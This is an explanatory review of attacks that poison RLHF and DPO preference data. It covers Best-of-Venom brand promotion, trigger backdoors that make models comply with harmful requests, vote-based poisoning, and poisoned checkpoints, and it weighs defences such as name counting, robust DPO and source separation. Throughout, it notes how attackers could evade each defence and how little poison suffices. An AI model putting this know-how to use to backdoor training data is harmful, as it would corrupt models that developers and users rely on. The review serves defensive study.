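The most useful pairs differ from model to model, so an attacker would struggle to use this method when adding pairs to a public dataset without knowing which model a developer will train. Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

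Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the labels, even when they selected which pairs to reverse, to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. Best-of-Venom also works without a trigger but needs only 1 to 5% poison because its goal is very different. Making a model harmful in general requires overriding thousands of unpoisoned pairs that favor harmless replies, while hardly any unpoisoned pairs count against mentioning a planted brand name.

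## Defences and the security of the preference data supply

### Finding the poisoned pairs

Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against their attack. They infer that anomaly detection and clustering would not easily filter out the poisoned replies, because these closely resemble the replies they imitate. GTR-XL, a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, produced similar numbers for both kinds of reply. They also scored as close on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. However, the researchers never ran a detector, and some of their data suggest that a simple one might work.

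The paper also gives the symmetric KL divergence between groups of replies. The measure compares how often two groups use each word, and it is zero when the frequencies are identical.

| Replies compared | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected | 0.151 | 0.108 |
| Preferred and poisoned | 0.271 | 0.319 |
| Rejected and poisoned | 0.349 | 0.365 |

By this measure, poisoned replies differ from preferred ones almost twice as much as rejected replies do on HH-RLHF, and three times as much on SHP. The target's name may account for much of the extra difference. If the divergence sums both directions, a word with frequency p in one body of text and q in the other adds (p − q) ln(p/q) to it. If "Pfizer" made up 1% of the words in the poisoned replies and 0.001% of those in the preferred replies, that word alone would add about 0.07, more than half of the 0.12 gap on HH-RLHF.

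A defender can count how often each name appears in the dataset, whereas calculating these divergences requires already knowing which replies are poisoned. Every poisoned pair names the target in at least one reply, so about one pair in 23 mentions Pfizer in the poisoned HH-RLHF, and about one in 100 in the poisoned SHP. A drug company that appears so often in answers about bread and skin care should stand out among the dataset's most frequent names. Counting would be less useful for a subject that people often discuss anyway, such as refugees, and an attacker could make each name less frequent by spreading the praise over several products.

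A developer could also search for repeated prompts, because each poisoned pair reuses the prompt of an original pair that stays in the dataset. Prompts in HH-RLHF are otherwise unique, so the search would find the poisoned pairs whatever name the attacker had chosen. Poisoned replies resemble the originals, which makes them hard to spot in the dataset as a whole, but they would be easier to recognise beside the originals. Repeated prompts are normal in SHP, but there a developer could check whether a reply really appeared on Reddit. An attacker could avoid the search for repeated prompts by writing new ones.

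Reply length is a weaker clue. In HH-RLHF, the winning reply is the longer one in 59% of ordinary pairs and 73% of poisoned-over-rejected pairs. In SHP, both shares are about 62%.

*SAFER* describes a more elaborate way to clean preference data. The researchers trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the reward model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They used 32 safety-related features to score how much safer the preferred reply in each pair was than the rejected one. Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are small, given that dropping pairs at random produced scores between 91.2 and 93.0 for the smaller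 model.

The method removed ordinary noisy pairs, but the researchers did not test it on pairs planted by an attacker. A filter built on safety features would probably let praise of Coca Cola through, although a defender could look for features that respond to brand names. An attacker can also use the scores to choose which labels to reverse. Reversing the labels on the highest-scoring 5% of pairs cut the smaller model's safety score to 71.8, while reversing a random 5% left it at 92.8.

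### Keeping the two training stages apart

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that developers take the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data, which may limit the effect of poisoned data they can't find. They tested this by using a clean reward model to rank the replies that their poisoned language models generated after fine-tuning and after each round of best-of-N. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model rarely put a reply naming the target at the top, even though such replies were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It did so often only when most of the samples named the target, leaving few alternatives.

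This was a simulation, because the researchers did not train the language model on the replies the clean model chose. In the later rounds, the clean model ranked samples from a language model that a poisoned reward model had already steered. With a clean reward model from the start, mentions might never have become so common, so the test may understate the protection. However, the protection may be weaker on SHP, where even the clean reward model usually scored PaLM 2's poisoned replies above the original preferred replies. If it also scored the language model's own mentions highly, they could spread without any poison in the reward model's data.

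*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports experiments that did include the retraining, on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The planted backdoor was meant to make a model comply with any harmful request that ended with a certain innocuous sentence. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) made the fine-tuned models comply with over 90% of harmful requests ending with that sentence. Training on clean preference data afterwards, with either PPO or DPO, brought that rate close to zero.

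Under PPO with clean fine-tuning data, reversing the labels on 5% of the reward model's preference pairs produced almost no harmful replies. Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data worked on the larger models but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The evidence on poisoning the reward model alone is partly unclear, because a caption attributes that test to the 1.7-billion-parameter model, on which every attack under PPO failed.

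Separating the sources therefore helps only if the attacker cannot reach both. Two datasets with different names are not separate if they draw on the same website or the same pool of annotators. The attacks on the two stages also have to match. When the researchers simulated two attackers with different triggers, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect after PPO. Two advertisers who each poisoned one stage for a different brand would probably not help each other either.

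DPO gives a developer less protection, because the preference data train the language model directly. On the smallest Qwen model, with clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs produced harmful replies to 92.8% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. Poisoning 1% of the preference pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples also reached 100%. The paper describes this as a more effective way to use the same 1.5% of poisoned data, but the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 23 examples.

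Adding a clean training stage can help. In Best-of-Venom, clean DPO training between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that a poisoned reward model could not restore it.

These results may not carry over fully to Best-of-Venom, which has no trigger. The clean preference data in this experiment rewarded refusals, the opposite of the planted behaviour. Few clean pairs oppose a planted brand, so clean training might remove it more slowly.

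### Training that tolerates some poison

How much poison an attacker needs is partly a mathematical question. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of added pairs D that solves

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \left\| \pi^\dagger - L(\overline{D} \cup D, \mu) \right\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The existing dataset is D̄, the starting model is μ, the training procedure is L, and the behaviour the attacker wants is π†, which gives a probability for every possible reply. The attack succeeds if the trained model is within distance ε of π†. The analysis assumes simple models, in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. It also assumes a powerful attacker who knows the whole setting and can write a pair of replies that differ in any desired way.

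The existing data limit even this attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises the result as requiring the number of added pairs to grow in proportion to the original dataset. Nika and colleagues also conclude that the further the attacker's goal is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model compared with RLHF.

A fixed proportion seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean data. A bound in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* suggests how both could be true. For an attacker who reverses labels in a simplified version of DPO,

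$$\text{labels to reverse} \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

where g† is the total pull that clean training would exert on the model's parameters if the model were already behaving as the attacker wanted. Reversing one label changes this pull by at most 2β, with β the DPO setting introduced earlier. An added pair can't pull harder than 2β either, so the same minimum applies to an attacker who adds pairs.

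If most clean pairs slightly oppose the attacker's goal, as when the goal is to make a model harmful in general, their combined opposition grows with the dataset, and so does the amount of poison needed. If the clean pairs have no bearing on the goal, adding more of them does not raise the amount needed, and the poison mainly has to overcome the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Promoting a rarely mentioned brand comes close to this second case. The number of poisoned pairs may then matter more than the poison ratio, and a developer could not count on diluting the poison with more clean data. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this, since they varied the amount of poison but never the size of the clean dataset.

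The same paper gives conditions under which no set of K reversed labels can reach a given goal. Attacks are hardest when the preference pairs are varied, because their effects then point in different directions and do not accumulate. The tests on real data were small. In one, the researchers reversed 7 labels among 50 SHP pairs and checked that their methods could recover those 7.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a defence on this mathematics. Their method measures the distance between the two replies' features in each pair, since reversing a label does the most damage when the replies differ most. It then drops the K pairs with the largest distances, where K is the highest number of reversed labels the developer expects. The distance is the same whichever reply is labelled better, so an attacker who only reverses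 labels cannot influence which pairs the method drops. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

They tested both versions on 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the resulting model's choices among 100 candidate replies and those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, dropping pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour, dropping pairs cut the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that test, both models were also penalised for moving away from the starting point.

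The defence discards good data along with bad. In tests with fewer reversed labels, this loss sometimes outweighed the benefit. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low. The proofs cover simple models built on fixed text features, not the full training of a language model.

Filtering out preference pairs whose replies are far apart would probably do little against Best-of-Venom. An attacker who writes the replies also controls the distance between them. A poisoned reply and its contrast reply are two versions of the same text, so the distance should be small and the filter would tend to keep the pair.

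### Rewards that need no preference labels

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can avoid preference data by using GRPO with fixed scoring rules. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* notes that other researchers have still poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generate some of the answers.

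A fixed rule can also miss unwanted content. If a model solves an equation correctly and then recommends a Coca Cola, the response still earns full marks because the final number is right. If the recommendation does not affect whether answers are correct, answers with and without it score equally well on average, so training on those scores does not discourage it. Poison from the fine-tuning data could therefore survive this stage more easily than a stage with clean preference data. A developer could add a rule against a brand name, but would first have to know which brand to look for.

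Simple rules cannot score qualities such as fairness or tact. Scoring these still requires judgements from people or another model, and whoever supplies the judgements can bias them.

### Who can tamper with the data

Several people handle preference data before a model is trained on them, and each can change different parts. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF controlled the prompts and labels but not the replies, whereas Reddit users supplied both replies and votes for SHP. For UltraFeedback, another public dataset, an AI model supplied the judgements. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that such AI judges have usually been trained with RLHF themselves, so a bias planted in a judge could pass into every dataset it labels.

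The Best-of-Venom attack requires writing both the replies and the labels, which is more control than a crowdworker has. The people best placed to do this are those who compile a public dataset, contribute to it in bulk, or publish a modified copy. A developer can detect a modified copy by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the original publisher's. This check would miss poison added before publication. Researchers still commonly use public datasets, and Yang and colleagues ran their tests on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

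Chatbot companies also collect preference data from their users, who can approve or disapprove of replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined whether a single user could exploit this to change a model for everyone. Their attacker can write prompts and vote, but the model writes all the replies. They simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, using 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. They trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals instead of pairs.

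Best-of-Venom reports attempts to make a language model believe in a made-up animal, accept false financial news, and write insecure code. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false statement about the animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and the false news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the poisoning.

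Results differed on open questions, which are closer to normal use. The model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, poisoning a model to promote a brand would be relatively easy, since a language model can already praise Coca Cola.

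The effect was far weaker with DPO, at 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% they report for the same data.

Best-of-Venom also shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker who controls a dataset can put the false statements straight into the training data, and when this was tested, the model repeated them in 93% of answers to open questions. For a company that trains on user feedback, controlling who can write replies therefore looks more important than controlling who can vote. Limiting the number of votes counted from each account would still be sensible, because the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In the test with false news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false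 answer 73% of the time.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by a Microsoft team in November 2026, concerns AI agents that write code. It describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Inspecting the preference data is not enough for a developer who downloads a reward model instead of training one, because the published model may not match the published data.

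The preference-poisoning results described here all come from researchers attacking models they had trained themselves. They show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen in practice. A real attack could be hard to recognise, because a model may also come to favour a brand if the people who provided honest preference data happened to like it.
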